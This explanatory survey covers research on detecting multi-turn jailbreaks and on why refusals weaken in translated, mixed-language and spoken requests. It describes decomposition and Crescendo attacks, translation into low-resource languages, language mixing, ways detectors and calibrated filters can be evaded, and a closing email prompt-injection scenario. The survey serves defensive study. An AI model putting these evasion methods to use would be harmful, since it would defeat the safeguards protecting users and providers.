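When the evidence of an attack is in how the turns fit together, as with Maya's questions, a detector has to read the whole conversation. The answering model's refusals offer limited protection against such attacks. In *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, splitting harmful tasks into innocent-looking parts cut GPT-4o's refusal rate from 50% to 10%. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* proposes adding an external monitor that follows the conversation, and provides 4,634 tasks for studying the problem. Other researchers have since built detectors that use neural networks, logical rules, calibrated thresholds and the path a conversation takes between subjects.

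### Whether the alarm comes in time

Recall counts an alarm even if it comes after the harmful reply has gone out. *SafeDream* therefore also measures early warning, using a quantity it calls lead:

lead = turn in which the model complies − turn of the alarm

The lead is positive if the alarm came before the model complied and negative if it came afterwards. A lead of zero is early enough only if the system can hold back the reply while checking it.

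A long lead isn't always a good sign, because a detector that raised an alarm at the first message of every attack would have the longest lead possible, but its alarms would be guesses. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) therefore gives each harmful conversation a harm window and counts an alarm as timely only if it falls inside. In Maya's case, the window might open when she returns to Saturday evening after the refusal and close when the assistant tells her to allow for twenty people.

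### Attention across messages

The obvious way to judge a conversation is to feed all of it into one network. But the computation needed for attention, the operation that relates words to one another, grows with the square of the text's length. For 24 messages of 256 words or word fragments each, every layer of the network would make about 38 million comparisons, versus about 1.6 million if the messages were processed one at a time.

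*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two networks. The first reads each message separately and produces a numerical summary of the message and a set of numbers for each word. The second compares the summaries, including their order and who wrote each message, so it can detect patterns such as a return to a refused subject. It can also use the numbers for individual words in any message. The detector outputs a probability that the conversation is a jailbreak and raises an alarm at 50% or more. It reads only up to the user's latest message, so a provider could use it to block a request before the model answers.

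Researchers at the security company Zscaler trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others. It had a recall of 92.1% and a false-positive rate of 2.8%, compared with 78.3% and 5.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 on the same conversations. When the researchers replaced the second network with a simple average of the summaries, recall fell to 75.6% and the false-positive rate rose to 4.6%. Much of the detector's success therefore seems to come from comparing the messages with one another.

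The comparison with Claude favours the detector, which had practice that Claude lacked, because its training and test sets draw on the same four collections of ordinary chat and on similar kinds of generated attack. Those four collections also supply 81% of the harmless test conversations and none of the attacks, so the detector may partly be recognising where a conversation came from. Hu and colleagues give only an overall false-positive rate. The detector raised about 230 false alarms, and if all of them fell on the 1,246 harmless conversations that the researchers generated as hard cases, the false-positive rate on those would be 18.5%.

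The researchers also define early detection as the first message at which the probability crosses the threshold, but report no results for it. The second network was trained on complete conversations, where it could use later messages to interpret earlier ones, so it may do considerably worse halfway through one. It also keeps only the latest 24 messages, or about 12 turns. The researchers leave testing against attackers who adapt to the detector for future work.

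### Rules that span several turns

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses explicit rules instead of a neural network's probability, which gives a reviewer little idea of what triggered the alarm. The system holds back the answering model's draft reply and searches the user's message, the draft and the recent history for 52 fixed text patterns. It uses the matches to determine which of 15 facts are true, such as whether the user has stated a harmful objective or the reply gives procedural detail.

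Ten rules describe forbidden combinations of these facts. Four apply within one turn, and six apply across two successive turns. One of the six is, in simplified form,

F(harmful objective ∧ X(request to continue ∧ substantive help))

Here F means "at some turn", X means "at the next turn" and ∧ means "and". The rule matches if the user states a harmful objective, then asks the model to continue, and the draft reply to that second message gives real help without refusing.

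The system needs only three states to check the rule: waiting, pending and violation. It starts in waiting and moves to pending when the user expresses a harmful objective. If the next turn completes the pattern, it moves to violation. Otherwise it returns to waiting, or stays in pending if the user has expressed a harmful objective again. When any rule matches, the system can withhold the draft and report the rule, the turns and the text that triggered it.

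The researchers tested SpecGuard on 10,075 stored conversations. The last column of the table follows from their count of attacks that only the two-turn rules caught.

| Test set | Recall | False-positive rate | Recall with the same-turn rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | 2.8% | 97% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | 10.7% | 88% |
| SafeMTData | 90.7% | 3.6% | 80% |

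On the same three sets, the best recall among four open filters that judged each turn separately was 63%, 49% and 58%. SpecGuard's advantage is therefore large, but most of it doesn't come from looking across turns, because most of the attacks in these sets already match a same-turn rule once the detector reads both the request and the reply. The two-turn rules are still worth having, since on the English set they caught 172 more attacks with only 14 more false alarms. Maya's question about food would probably match none of the ten rules, because it neither states a forbidden objective nor refers back to one.

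The developers prove that the system raises an alarm exactly when the facts satisfy a rule. The proof starts from the 15 facts, so it doesn't cover mistakes in extracting them from ordinary language. If an attacker words a request so that the patterns miss it, the rules have no facts to evaluate. The tests didn't include any attempts to evade the patterns, although the developers acknowledge that publishing the rules could help someone do so.

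SpecGuard also gives no warning before the model starts to help, because every rule requires evidence from the reply. It can still prevent the harm if the provider holds back each reply until the check is complete. The check averaged about 14 milliseconds per turn with four processes running on an ordinary computer, so waiting for the full draft would probably inconvenience users more than the check itself.

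### A threshold with a statistical guarantee

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) works out where to set the threshold for an existing safety filter. After each turn, it scores the conversation for safety. One version of the score combines the filter's estimate that the latest turn is a jailbreak with how unusual that turn is, measured by its distance from the five most similar turns in a collection of harmless chats. If the score is at or below the threshold, the system withholds the reply and ends the conversation. A second mode decides before the model writes a reply, which saves computation but gives the filter less evidence.

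To set the threshold, a provider collects *n* attack conversations and marks the last turn at which stopping each one would still prevent the harm. It then chooses the share of attacks it wants to stop, γ, and finds the least strict threshold for which

number of attacks stopped in time ≥ (n + 1)γ

With 99 attacks and a target of 90%, the threshold has to stop 90 of them. The provider can then expect at least a 90% chance of stopping a new attack in time. The method needs few examples, but with fewer than nine it can't meet the condition for 90%, and the system has to stop every conversation.

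The guarantee holds however poor the filter is. It doesn't require the turns within a conversation to be independent, or attack turns to look more harmful on average than harmless ones. That second condition wasn't met for the CUSUM monitor in Pratap and colleagues' test. The guarantee is still narrower than it may sound.

The guarantee is an average over attacks and possible calibration samples, so a strategy that makes up a tenth of all attacks could succeed every time without violating a 90% guarantee. It also applies to one conversation at a time, so an attacker can still improve the odds by starting new ones.

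A low attack success rate doesn't limit false refusals, since a system that blocks every request also blocks every attack. It is more useful to measure how much protection remains at a tolerable false-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues did this at 5%, using both an ordinary answering model and one they had instructed to comply, which left nearly all the blocking to the filter. The table gives the attack success rates.

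| Source of the attacks | Compliant model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| People | 47.2% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.4% | 3.8% |

Conf-Guard stopped 53% of the human-written attacks, all of which succeeded against the compliant model without a filter. To keep false refusals at 5% in that test, γ, the guaranteed minimum share of attacks stopped, had to be as low as 44.5%, compared with 97% for the attacks written by GPT-4.1. Allowing 15% false refusals raised the share of human-written attacks stopped from 53% to 81%. These figures have a margin of about ten points either way, because the test contained only 89 attacks and 89 harmless conversations.

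The gap may be due to the harmless conversations as well as the human attackers. In the human-written test, the harmless conversations came from WildChat, a collection of real people's chats with a chatbot, whereas in the other tests a model wrote them. Real chats may be harder to tell from attacks.

The guarantee assumes that new attacks are exchangeable with the calibration attacks, which means that shuffling them all together would not change their joint probability distribution. In practice, they have to come from the same source. An attacker may change tactics from turn to turn, provided that the calibration attackers could do the same. But an attacker who learns how the guard reacts and then invents a new approach breaks this assumption, and the guarantee no longer holds.

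Zhang and colleagues tried a mild version of this. They calibrated the threshold on ten attack strategies and tested it on three others, including Crescendo. The promised share usually held, but not with some filters. An adaptive attacker would be a harder test. The guard judged conversations that already existed, so no attacker could try something else after it ended one.

### The path of a conversation, and the length artefact

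*PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) converts each message in a conversation into an embedding and treats the conversation as a path through those points. It measures the path's total length, the distance between its ends, how direct it is and how its movement varies over time. A simple classifier uses these measurements to estimate the chance that an attack will succeed, and it could do so after any turn.

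The data came from 7,525 Crescendo attacks, each limited to eight turns, on four open models. About 70% succeeded. The classifier separated successful attacks from failed ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.991 (random guessing gives 0.5).

Nearly all of this was an artefact of conversation length. The attacking program stopped as soon as it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, whereas failed attacks used all eight turns. Counting turns was therefore almost enough to tell them apart. Removing the turn count from the classifier's input made no difference, because the length of the path also increases with each message. A live monitor can't use this information, because the final turn count is known only when the attack is over.

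Ozmen and Majumdar estimate how much of the separation came from length. They assume that length and shape are independent and that each follows a bell curve with the same spread in successful and failed attacks. Then

AUC = Φ(d / √2), with d² = d²(length) + d²(shape)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *d* is the distance between the two groups in standard deviations. An AUC of 0.991 corresponds to a distance of 3.35. With length held equal, the best AUC was 0.70, a distance of 0.74. Shape therefore accounts for about 5% of the squared distance ((0.74 / 3.35)²), and length for the other 95%.

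To make the conversations equal in length, the researchers kept the 2,926 that reached six turns and cut each one to its first six. They then removed more turns from the end to see how early the remaining signal appeared. For comparison, they ran Llama Guard 4, a standard safety filter, on the same text.

| Turns available | AUC from the path | AUC from Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
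| 5 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

There is some signal even after two turns, but it is too weak to act on alone. At six turns, the best version of the classifier, which represents messages by the words they contain, caught 68% of the successful attacks and also flagged about 40% of the failed ones. An embedding model, which needs more compute, did slightly worse.

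Even this weak signal may not carry over to a real service. The six-turn set contains nearly all the failed attacks but only about 12% of the successful ones, because most successful attacks ended sooner. Some of the signal may also come from differences between the answering models, whose attack success rates ranged from 48% to 81%. Most importantly, every conversation in the experiment was an attack, so the results show how well the path predicts which attacks will succeed, but not whether it separates attackers from ordinary users. The researchers tried only Crescendo, and their attacker did not know about the detector.

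The length artefact could affect any test in which attacks and harmless conversations differ in length. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results with and without matching the lengths. Hu and colleagues included 278 long harmless conversations in their test to guard against this. *SafeDream* addresses a similar problem by matching the topics of harmless conversations to those of the attacks.

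### When more context makes detection worse

A whole conversation contains more evidence than one message, but also more irrelevant text. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* using GradSafe, a detector that other researchers had built for single prompts. GradSafe pairs the user's text with an agreeable reply, "Sure", and computes a gradient, which shows how the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. Harmful requests tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so GradSafe scores a request by how closely its gradient matches that direction.

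To apply the method to dialogue, the researchers scored the user's messages in groups of various sizes and kept the highest score. They also scored all the messages together. The table gives the AUC against 2,000 WildChat conversations matched in length to the human-written attacks.

| Attacks and model | One message at a time | Three at a time | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 537 human-written attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
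| 149 successful Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 537 human-written attacks, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

On Llama, at a false-positive rate of 10%, the detector's recall on the human-written attacks fell from 51% with single messages to 32% with the whole conversation. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution. As a simplified example, suppose that one message has a gradient pointing exactly in the harmful direction, and three others have equally strong gradients at right angles to it and to one another. The similarity between their sum and the harmful direction is 1/√4, or half that of the first message alone.

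Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because on Qwen the detector did slightly better with all the messages together. It also can't explain why GradSafe failed on Crescendo even when it checked one message at a time. An AUC of 0.31 means that GradSafe usually scored successful attacks as less harmful than ordinary chats. The attackers' messages were neutral and formal, and the harmful content appeared in the replies, which the detector never reads. The attacking program wasn't trying to evade GradSafe, so an adaptive attacker might do even better.

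Conversation history can help or hurt a detector, depending on how the detector uses it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, giving Llama Guard 3 the history raised the success rate of Gemini's attacks on the compliant model from 48% to 73%, at the same 5% false-positive rate. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports that a different detector improved when given the user's earlier messages. Its false-positive rate fell from 51.2% to 22.0%, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 6.3% to 4.2%. Hu and colleagues' experiment suggests one reason for the difference, because averaging the messages gave much worse results than using a network that could pick out the relevant ones.

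### Testing on real people's chats

The choice of harmless conversations can matter as much as the choice of attacks. Sheta and colleagues first compared the human-written attacks with 183 harmless conversations that Gemini had written about subjects such as cooking and travel. With three messages at a time, GradSafe had an AUC of 0.98. At the threshold that worked best on this set, it flagged 8.7% of the Gemini conversations but 90.9% of the WildChat conversations.

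*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports that a detector using a threshold taken from one test set flagged all 120 ordinary conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users had chosen to share. After recalibration, the same detector flagged none of about 1,000 such conversations, while another flagged between 12% and 20%, depending on the calibration set. The sample excluded conversations with known unsafe keywords, which probably made it easier than real traffic.

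The best result that includes real chats comes from *Peak + Accumulation* (2026), which combines a conversation's highest suspicion score with a score that builds up over its turns. It achieved 90.8% recall with a 1.2% false-positive rate on 10,654 conversations. The false alarms came from WildChat users who were role-playing, writing fiction or discussing what AI can do. The scores depend on fixed text patterns, so attackers could try to evade them by rewording their messages.

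Stored chats are also an imperfect substitute for live traffic. Sheta and colleagues found jailbreak templates and other adversarial-looking text in their WildChat sample and deliberately kept them, so some of the alarms they counted as false may have been justified. Stored chats also cannot show how people would behave after a detector interrupted them.

Sheta and colleagues advise providers to set thresholds using their own users' harmless conversations, and to do so separately for each answering model. When they applied the threshold from the Llama tests to Qwen, the detector flagged between 39% and 83% of the WildChat conversations, depending on how many messages it scored together.

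## Why refusals weaken in translated and mixed-language requests

An attacker who translates a request can send it all in one message instead of spreading it over many turns. The answering model may understand the request well enough to help, yet not refuse it as it would in English.

### Learning to understand and learning to refuse

A model learns its languages in pre-training, from text drawn largely from the web, and can gain a working knowledge of a language that makes up a tiny share of that text. It learns to refuse later, in safety training, from far fewer examples, most of them in English. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attribute weaker refusals in languages other than English to this difference in language coverage.

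Refusals learned in English carry over to other languages, but unevenly. *LSR* (2026) cites an earlier finding that training on human preferences cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones. Researchers usually count a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

Tokenisation may add to the problem. Before a model processes a message, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common sequences get their own tokens, so an English word is often a single token, while a word in a rarer language may be split into several fragments that mean little separately. The model then receives a dangerous word as very different tokens from the one it learned to react to in safety training. However, fragmentation also makes the request harder to understand, so it can't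 by itself explain why a model would understand a request but not refuse it. The main studies of refusal across languages did not isolate the effect of tokenisation, so how much it contributes is unknown.

### The first tests, in 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions into 12 languages and sent them to GPT-4. They translated the replies back into English, and human annotators sorted them into harmful answers, refusals and unclear replies. The table groups the languages and gives the lowest and highest rate in each group.

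| Language of the request | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Four high-resource languages | 1–7% | 92–99% | 0–3% |
| Four medium-resource languages | 2–13% | 81–96% | 1–6% |
| Two low-resource languages, replies mostly clear | 43–53% | 17–45% | 12–30% |
| Two low-resource languages, replies mostly unclear | 16–29% | 5–18% | 66–67% |

The paper is best known for a higher figure, 79%, which is the share of instructions that worked in at least one of the four low-resource languages. This is close to the 84% expected if success in each language were independent of the others. A refusal in one language therefore did little to predict whether GPT-4 would refuse the same request in another.

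Deng and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-4 and the older ChatGPT model on 315 harmful prompts that native speakers had translated into nine languages. In the three low-resource languages, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 10.2% of the prompts and ChatGPT to 14.9%, compared with less than 1% for both in English.

These rates are much lower than Yong and colleagues' rates for low-resource languages, and the choice of languages probably explains much of the gap. Both teams tested Bengali on GPT-4 and got nearly the same results, 13.3% and 12.7%, even though they used different prompts and only one team had human translators. Yong and colleagues classed Bengali as medium-resource, while Deng and colleagues classed it as low-resource.

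In a second test, Deng and colleagues added a known English jailbreak instruction to each prompt. Unsafe answers rose to 40.7% for GPT-4 and 80.9% for ChatGPT, averaged over the nine languages. With English prompts, the rates were 28.3% and 72.1%, so most of the increase came from the instruction rather than the translation. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues also found that the same malicious prompts drew unsafe responses more often in lower-resource languages.

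### Why a middling command can be the most dangerous

To give a harmful answer, a model has to understand the request and then fail to refuse it:

share of harmful answers = share of requests understood × share of those not refused

Suppose a model understands 99% of harmful requests in a major language and fails to refuse 2% of those. It then gives a harmful answer to about 2% of all harmful requests. In a language it knows moderately well, it might understand 70% and fail to refuse 70% of those, so it would give a harmful answer to 49%. In a language it hardly knows, it might understand only 30% and again fail to refuse 70% of those, so it would give a harmful answer to 21%.

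Yong and colleagues' figures fit this pattern. Excluding unclear replies, 47% to 86% of GPT-4's replies in the four low-resource languages were harmful, and harmful replies were no more common on average in the two languages with mostly clear replies than in the other two. The pairs differed mainly in how often GPT-4 gave an intelligible reply. Four languages are a small sample, though, and some of the unclear replies may reflect bad machine translation more than the model's own limits.

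The pattern implies that a model could become more dangerous in a language as its command of that language improves, if its safety training does not keep pace. Poor command of a language also makes a model's harmful answers less useful. Yong and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's answers in low-resource languages were often coherent but less detailed than those obtained with an English jailbreak.

### What refusal looks like inside a model

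With open models, researchers can look for the point at which refusal fails. They record the model's activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones, average each set, and subtract:

refusal direction = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

Each request then gets a score for how far its activation extends along this direction. Earlier work in English had shown that the direction affects behaviour as well as reflecting it. Removing it from the activations makes the model answer requests it would have refused, and adding it makes the model refuse requests it would have answered.

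Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, extended the method to 14 languages. Removing the English direction largely eliminated refusals in the other languages too, and directions from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well. A model therefore doesn't seem to learn a separate way of refusing for each language. Yet on the three models the researchers compared most closely, compliance with harmful requests ranged from 0.4% to 9.6% in English and from 57% to 83% in the one clearly low-resource language.

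Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker refusals outside English to models separating harmful requests from harmless ones less cleanly. Their measurements only partly support this. Llama 3.1 scored 0.50 for separation in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in the low-resource language, with higher scores meaning cleaner separation. Although German had the lowest score, the model complied with only 3.5% of harmful requests in German, compared with 83% in the low-resource language, so poor separation can't fully explain the missing refusals.

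Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) offer a better explanation in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They extended the data to 23 languages and tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, high-resource languages | Harmful requests refused, low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
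| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |

Even in the low-resource languages, a score based on the direction from high-resource languages usually separated harmful requests from harmless ones, with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages. But the scores were lower overall. Suppose harmless requests in English score about 1, harmful ones score about 5, and the model refuses anything above 3. If the same requests in another language score 0 and 2, the harmful ones still score higher, but the model refuses none of them.

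The researchers tested this by adding the direction artificially, which restored many of the missing refusals. The addition had to be larger for low-resource languages than for high-resource ones.

The paper's title is still too simple. Aziz and colleagues built a correction that classified each request and added the direction only to those it judged harmful, then examined the harmful requests that the models still answered. On Gemma, the classifier had mistaken 94% of these for harmless, so the problem there was mostly recognition. On Qwen, the classifier had recognised 68% as harmful, but the model answered them even with the direction added.

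Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reach a bleaker conclusion. They worked with Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and measured how much of the English signal remained when the request was in another language:

signal retained = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

Each r is the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests in that language, and the dot denotes the dot product. A value of 100% would mean that the full English signal remained. Nearly every combination of language and model kept less than 10%, and several values were negative. The exception was Swahili on Llama, at 27%. Requests adapted to local culture gave much the same results as literal translations, so unfamiliar cultural references do not seem to be the main cause.

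A weak signal doesn't necessarily contradict Aziz and colleagues' findings, because a small difference in average scores can still separate harmful from harmless requests if the scores within each group vary little. A negative value is harder to reconcile with their findings, since it means harmful requests scored lower than harmless ones on average. Oppong and colleagues found slightly negative values for literal translations into Swahili and Amharic on Qwen2.5, while Aziz and colleagues could tell harmful and harmless requests apart in both languages on a Qwen2.5 model.

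Differences in method could account for this. Oppong and colleagues took their main measurements at the same layer of every model and used only English for comparison. Aziz and colleagues combined ten languages and chose the layer where removing the direction had the greatest effect on refusals. The account from Aziz and colleagues is better supported because they also measured whether the models actually refused, which Oppong and colleagues did not.

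In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) found a mixture of the two on Qwen2.5-14B. The model complied with 88% and 92% of harmful requests in two low-resource languages. Adding the English refusal direction lowered these rates to 41% and 43%, which suggests that the model was often able to refuse but that the request alone didn't trigger a refusal. Directions calculated from those two languages had little or no effect, even on requests in the same language. A usable refusal direction may exist only in languages where the model already refuses fairly often.

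In Belarusian, Ivanova's third language, the model behaved much more as it did in English. It complied with 25% of harmful requests, and adding the English direction lowered that to 1%. Belarusian is close to Russian, which probably helps. One of the other two languages is also close to a better-supported language but uses a different alphabet, and the model hardly ever refused in it. Tokenisation could be part of the reason, since the same word in another alphabet produces different tokens, but one language is far too little evidence to conclude that.

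All four studies examine fairly small open models, and larger models may carry refusals over to other languages better. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to refuse in 12 European languages. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model kept strong safety behaviour, while smaller models struggled, especially with low-resource languages.

### What has changed since 2023

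Translating a single request no longer works as well on commercial models. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven of them in English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiXhosa and isiZulu: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-3-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash. On 47 single prompts from Deng and colleagues' collection, only DeepSeek gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time in any language, and its highest rate was 17%.

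The improvement is smaller than Marx and Dunaiski suggest. They compare their results with a rate of 83% that they attribute to Deng and colleagues' test of ChatGPT in Kiswahili. That rate must include the English jailbreak instruction, because translation alone averaged only 14.9% across three low-resource languages, including Kiswahili. A fairer comparison is 10–15% in 2023 with mostly under 10% in the newer test. The newer models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results may not apply to the models that companies offer now.

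Multi-turn attacks worked far better than single prompts. Marx and Dunaiski took 55 conversations from a collection of successful jailbreaks written by people, translated the user's messages with Google Translate, and sent them to the models in order. In English, the models produced harmful responses in 53% to 84% of the conversations. We can't attribute all of the difference to the number of turns, because only the conversations had been selected for having already worked against some model.

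Translation gave the attacker no advantage in these conversations. The average success rate was highest in English and lowest in isiXhosa and isiZulu, where the models also produced more irrelevant or garbled replies. The rate in Afrikaans was close to that in English, although Afrikaans has about the same share of Common Crawl as Kiswahili. Afrikaans descends from Dutch, a larger language, so a model may understand it partly through Dutch. The amount of text in a language is only a rough guide to how a model will respond to it.

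### Native speakers and machine translation

To find out how much translation quality mattered, Marx and Dunaiski also had native speakers correct the first machine-translated message and then continue the conversation themselves for up to ten turns.

| Language | Automated script | Native speakers | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | 15.3 | 21% |
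| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | 20.0 | 29% |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | 1.0 | 2% |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | 12.7 | 26% |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | 12.3 | 27% |

(The paper's introduction gives the gain for isiZulu as 312.65%. This is evidently a misprint for the 12.65 points in its results.)

Human speakers outperformed the script by 15 points even in English, which needed no translation. This makes it hard to accept Marx and Dunaiski's conclusion that translation quality is the critical factor. Unlike the script, the speakers could respond to what the model had just said, and that advantage alone could account for the gains in isiZulu and isiXhosa.

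The comparison has other problems. The speakers talked to only three models, while the script's averages are consistent with 55 conversations with each of seven models. Individual skill also mattered a lot. Success rates for the isiZulu speakers ranged from 29% to 79%, so at least one did worse than the script.

Marx and Dunaiski also report correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 between translation quality and attack success. But a language with little text online is likely to be hard for both Google Translate and the answering model. Translation quality therefore tends to rise with the model's understanding of the language, so the correlation can't show which one made the attacks succeed.

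Even so, the experiment is a good reason to distrust safety tests that rely on machine translation. If a garbled translation produces a garbled reply, a test that counts every reply as safe unless it is harmful will record that reply as a refusal. Marx and Dunaiski tried to avoid this by translating each prompt back into English and keeping only those that best matched the originals. That left 55 of the 537 conversations, which may have been unusually simple.

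Testing a model with fluent machine translations can also make it look safer than it is. Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, built one set of mixed-language prompts from human translations and another from translations by a language model. Five of the six models tested understood the machine-translated prompts better, and none gave more harmful answers to them. Attacks on GPT-3.5 succeeded 22.7% of the time with the machine-translated prompts and 29.5% of the time with the human-translated ones. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the human translators used slang and indirect expressions, while the language model used formal, direct wording that is easier to recognise as harmful.

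### Mixing languages within a sentence

To find out about her surprise party, Maya could ask, "Who's organising la fiesta del sábado?" A model that knows English and Spanish would easily understand the question. Many bilingual people write this way, so a provider can't treat mixed language as suspicious in itself.

Mixed-language requests, unlike translated ones, don't require the model to be proficient enough in any single language to understand the whole request. If one phrase is in a language the model handles poorly, the surrounding words can supply the meaning, but the sentence still looks unlike most of the model's safety training data. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a survey of language mixing, also points to dilution, in which the keywords a defence would look for are spread over several languages.

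Yoo and colleagues had GPT-4o combine versions of the same harmful request in ten languages into one mixed-language prompt, for each of Deng and colleagues' 315 prompts. GPT-4o also scored each reply separately on whether it was unsafe and whether the model being tested had understood the request. The table compares the mixed prompts with the English originals and with human translations into one low-resource language.

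| Model | ASR, English | ASR, translated | ASR, mixed | Mixed prompts understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15.4% | 19.0% | 29.5% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | 21.0% | 26.0% | 67% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3% | 8.9% | 3.2% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.3% | 28.6% | 33.6% | 78% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 20.5% | 41.1% | 46.7% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.1% | 37.2% | 43.2% | 70% |

Mixing languages at least roughly doubled the English attack success rate on every model, and it worked better than translation on all but Claude 3 Sonnet. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Claude had seen many of the prompts in training, since most came from a dataset Anthropic had published. The abstract's claim that mixing achieved "46.7% more attacks" than English doesn't match these results, where the smallest relative increase is about 90%.

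Models fail to understand some mixed-language requests, which hides part of the effect. If every unsafe reply came from a request the model understood, GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to about 39% of the mixed-language requests it understood, compared with 15% in English.

The prompts contained an average of almost eight languages each, far more than ordinary bilingual writing uses. Attack success rose with the number of languages and with the share of low-resource ones. But in a smaller comparison on GPT-4o and Llama 3, mixing just two languages was already more effective than using one.

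### Mixed languages in speech

*SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) tested nine models that accept spoken requests directly, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with synthetic speech in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. It used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless counterparts, each in single-language versions and in ten two-language mixtures. GPT-4.1 sorted the replies to the harmful requests into refusals, unsafe answers and off-topic replies. The table gives averages over the nine models.

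| Reply to a harmful request | One language | English and another | Two languages other than English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 81.5% | 79.3% | 69.8% |
| Off-topic reply | 2.0% | 3.7% | 9.3% |
| Unsafe answer | 16.4% | 17.0% | 20.9% |

Mixing English with another language made little difference. With two other languages, refusals fell by almost 12 points, but unsafe answers rose by only 4.5. Off-topic replies account for the rest of the drop in refusals, so reporting only refusals would have made the danger look more than twice as large.

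Mixing languages made harmless requests harder for the models to understand. The share they carried out fell from 70.9% in one language to 55.7% in mixtures without English, and off-topic replies rose from 4.6% to 16.7%. Poor understanding alone should also have made unsafe answers to harmful requests rarer, but they became more common. This is the best evidence in the study that refusal weakened separately from understanding.

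Leaving out English may explain some of the increase, however. The single-language average includes English, which usually had the lowest rate of unsafe answers, while the last column contains no English. A comparison with French, German, Italian and Spanish on their own would show how much the mixing itself contributed. Off-topic and unsafe replies are also harder to tell apart from each other than from refusals. In mixtures without English, GPT-4.1's labels matched those of human annotators for only 77% of replies, and most disagreements were between off-topic and unsafe.

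The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. When requests mixed languages other than English instead of using a single language, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 6.8% to 16.8% on GPT-4o and from 2.7% to 7.9% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but fell from 24.8% to 10.7% on SALMONN, an open model. Voxtral, another open model, correctly carried out 68.5% of the harmless requests in those mixtures and gave unsafe answers to 49.8% of the harmful ones. Its unsafe rate in a single language was almost as high, at 46.8%, so its main problem was weak refusal in general.

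Eight of the nine models processed the sound directly instead of transcribing it first, so the way a tokeniser splits unfamiliar written words can't explain why most of them refused less often. Adding meaningless spoken words to the requests reduced refusals further, although the models rarely gave those words a harmful meaning.

Ceccatelli and colleagues also tried instructing the models to restate each request in English and check its intent before answering. Refusals of harmful requests rose on seven of the nine models, but GPT-4o's refusal rate for harmless requests rose from about 11% to 89%.

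## How safety filters behave across languages

A safety filter could compensate for an answering model that refuses less often in some languages, but most filters were also trained mainly on English. In other languages, a filter can miss attacks or block harmless messages because they differ from its training data. The damage depends on the filter and on whether the attack itself is in another language or only the targeted person's request is.

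### When only the user's request changes

Suppose a Turkish speaker asks an assistant to go through her email and pay a bill, and one of the emails contains a hidden instruction to send money to a stranger. Before the assistant acts, a filter checks her request, the record of what the assistant has read and done, and the proposed payment. The payment is equally dangerous whatever language she wrote in, so the filter should give the same result as it would if she had written in English.

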